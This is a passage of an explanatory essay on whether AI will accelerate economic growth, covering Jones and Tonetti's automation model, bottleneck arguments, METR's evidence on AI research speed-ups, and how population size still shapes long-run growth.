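Jones and Tonetti asked Deep Research, an AI research tool from OpenAI, to list essential tasks in US industries and judge how far firms had automated each one in each decade. By this measure, machines did 33 per cent of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. Each year, firms automated about 1.7 per cent of the tasks that people still did.

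They combined these figures with official data on output, wages and capital, and set σ at 0.3. Their estimates imply that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened.

Jones and Tonetti call their measurement of automation "heroic", and their estimate of the gap between machines and people depends heavily on it. If firms had actually automated at half the rate the AI tool reported, the estimated gap would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1.

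To model the future, they added an idea equation with λ at 1 and β at 3, in which automation speeds up research as well as production. More ideas lead to better machines, which take over more tasks and help find more ideas. They ran the model with two speeds of improvement.

| | Machines improve as in private business since 1950 | All machines improve as fast as computers have |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of machines over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
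| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite around 2060, if machines can do every task |

If people always have to do 3 per cent of the tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. In the slower version, this requirement makes no visible difference for 75 years.

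The results have changed with revisions to the model. Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of the authors' February talk, mentions only a slow path, with explosive growth some 75 years away. A fast path appears in the March draft, and by May its growth rate for 2040 had risen to 13 per cent. Weak links slow growth on both paths, but the forty-year forecast depends mostly on an assumption about how fast machines improve.

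### Whether past automation is a guide to AI

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that there is nothing particularly "AI" about the model, whose parts would have been familiar to an economist ten years earlier. In the model, a new idea improves machines at every task at once, whereas real companies would aim their research at whichever task was holding them back. AI could also be a new kind of worker that companies could add in any number. And it might change λ and β, for instance by helping scientists find and combine earlier work.

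Companies already had an incentive to target bottlenecks between 1950 and 2023, so the measured pace of automation includes their efforts. The stronger objection to relying on that pace is that AI is a new kind of worker. Engineers used to design a separate machine for each task, and the old pace would be a poor guide to a system that could learn new tasks by itself.

The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), from Bayesian Investor, takes this view furthest. It notes that the model's data end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI could have much effect on them. The post predicts that robots will match a typical worker around 2030 and that the economy will grow by at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. A shortage of workers would not then limit growth, though a shortage of energy might.

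That forecast holds only if robots improve as quickly as AI has on computer-based tasks, and the post offers little evidence that they will beyond early demonstrations of dexterity. Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car, which was still spreading slowly more than twenty years after a well-known 2005 race for driverless vehicles, though one slow technology doesn't settle the matter either.

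### Evidence from late 2026

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding correct answers, has improved models at mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers. Mathematics also has unusually few bottlenecks, since proving a theorem doesn't require laboratory work.

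METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, tested models on AI research tasks. It measures a task's length by how long people take to finish it. Newsroom America reports that in METR's original results, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

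The models did worse where success depended on judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to use when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good, as with choosing a research direction.

METR also studied how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

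Outsiders can check little of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

It is too early to tell whether these advances have raised total factor productivity. The series that Jones and Tonetti use ends in 2023, and the estimates they cite are forecasts. In 2024, Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade, while Aghion and Bunel expected 0.7. Over ten years, these rates would raise productivity by about 1 and 7 per cent respectively.

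### Laboratories, trials and time

How much AI could speed up other research depends on how much of the work it can do. The economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones) calculated the effect in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He assumes that a third of research spending now goes to machines of all kinds and that σ is about 1/2. The table gives the largest possible increase in the rate of progress on a fixed budget, which assumes AI is infinitely good at the tasks it does. The figure for half of the human tasks comes from applying his formula.

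| What AI does | Progress speeds up by at most |
|---|---|
| Half of the work that machines do now | 1.44 times |
| All of the work that machines do now | 2.25 times |
| The same, plus a quarter of human tasks | 4 times |
| The same, plus half of human tasks | 9 times |
| The same, plus nine-tenths of human tasks | 225 times |

The gains here are larger than in Charles Jones's software example, because a laboratory that no longer pays for some tasks can spend that money on the others. But even unlimited intelligence produces less than tenfold progress until AI takes over about half of researchers' tasks. After that, each additional task AI takes over matters more than the one before.

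The value of σ comes from an earlier study by Benjamin Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They estimated how a team's results depended on its different members, so the value may not hold for machines.

He expects the share of tasks that AI can do to vary greatly between fields. Pure mathematics and software design consist almost entirely of thinking, but a new cancer drug also has to be tested in cells, animals and people, and particle physics needs accelerators. A cleverer researcher cannot shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years, though AI could still help by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail.

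The doubling at Anthropic is within these limits, since it is below even the 2.25 times that Jones's formula allows before AI takes over any human task. Davidson (2026) goes further in *Updates from METR report*, arguing that the doubling rules out the strictest theories of bottlenecks, because research labour at Anthropic had grown much faster than before but computing power had not. He thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. He also attributes part of the speed-up to AI happening to be easier to improve during that period.

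### What would remain of the population argument

Population still matters in the slower version of Jones and Tonetti's model, however much AI there is. They calculate a number, Φ (phi), for how strongly growth feeds on itself. When Φ is below 1, long-run growth in income per person is

(Φ/(1 − Φ)) × population growth

In the slower version Φ is 0.95, so income eventually grows 19 times as fast as population. Population is assumed to grow by 1 per cent a year for ever, so income growth reaches 19 per cent a year. If population grew by 0.1 per cent, income would grow by 1.9 per cent, and if population stopped growing, income eventually would too. People still matter in this version because machines never take over every task. In the fast version Φ is about 2, and growth explodes even with a constant population.

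We cannot tell from the evidence whether Φ is above or below 1 for the economy. Under the paper's approximate formula, Φ reaches 1 when machines take over 1.75 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. The paper's estimate of this rate, based on the AI tool's judgements, is 1.7 per cent.

If AI only makes researchers more productive and cannot work without them, the Empty Planet result still holds, but income per person levels off at a higher level. In the earlier example, with β at 3 and a population shrinking by 1 per cent a year, it levelled off at 1.6 times today's level. If AI made every researcher ten times as productive from now on, it would level off at 3.1 times today's level. If AI made them a hundred times as productive, the figure would be 6.7 times.

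People may continue judging research for longer than they continue doing it. A computer can confirm that a proof is correct, but mathematicians decide whether the theorem is valuable, and patients decide whether a treatment is worth its side effects. Suppose AI produces 100,000 promising drug designs a year and the world's hospitals can test only 1,000. More designs would then only improve the choice of which 1,000 to test, and progress would depend on the number of doctors, patients and laboratories.

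People also pay for research, through taxes and as customers. The number of people matters less if machines make them richer, since half as many people with twice the income can spend as much in total. But spending on a particular product may not rise with income. For example, a patient cured by one course of a drug has no reason to buy a second, however rich they are.

AI could make up for a smaller market by lowering the cost of invention. In the earlier example of a drug for a rare disease, having a quarter as many people in the world raised the development cost per patient from $12,500 to $50,000. If AI cut the total development cost from $1 billion to $250 million, the cost per patient would return to $12,500. But if clinical trials made up $600 million of the original total and AI could eliminate only the other $400 million, the cost per patient would still be $30,000.
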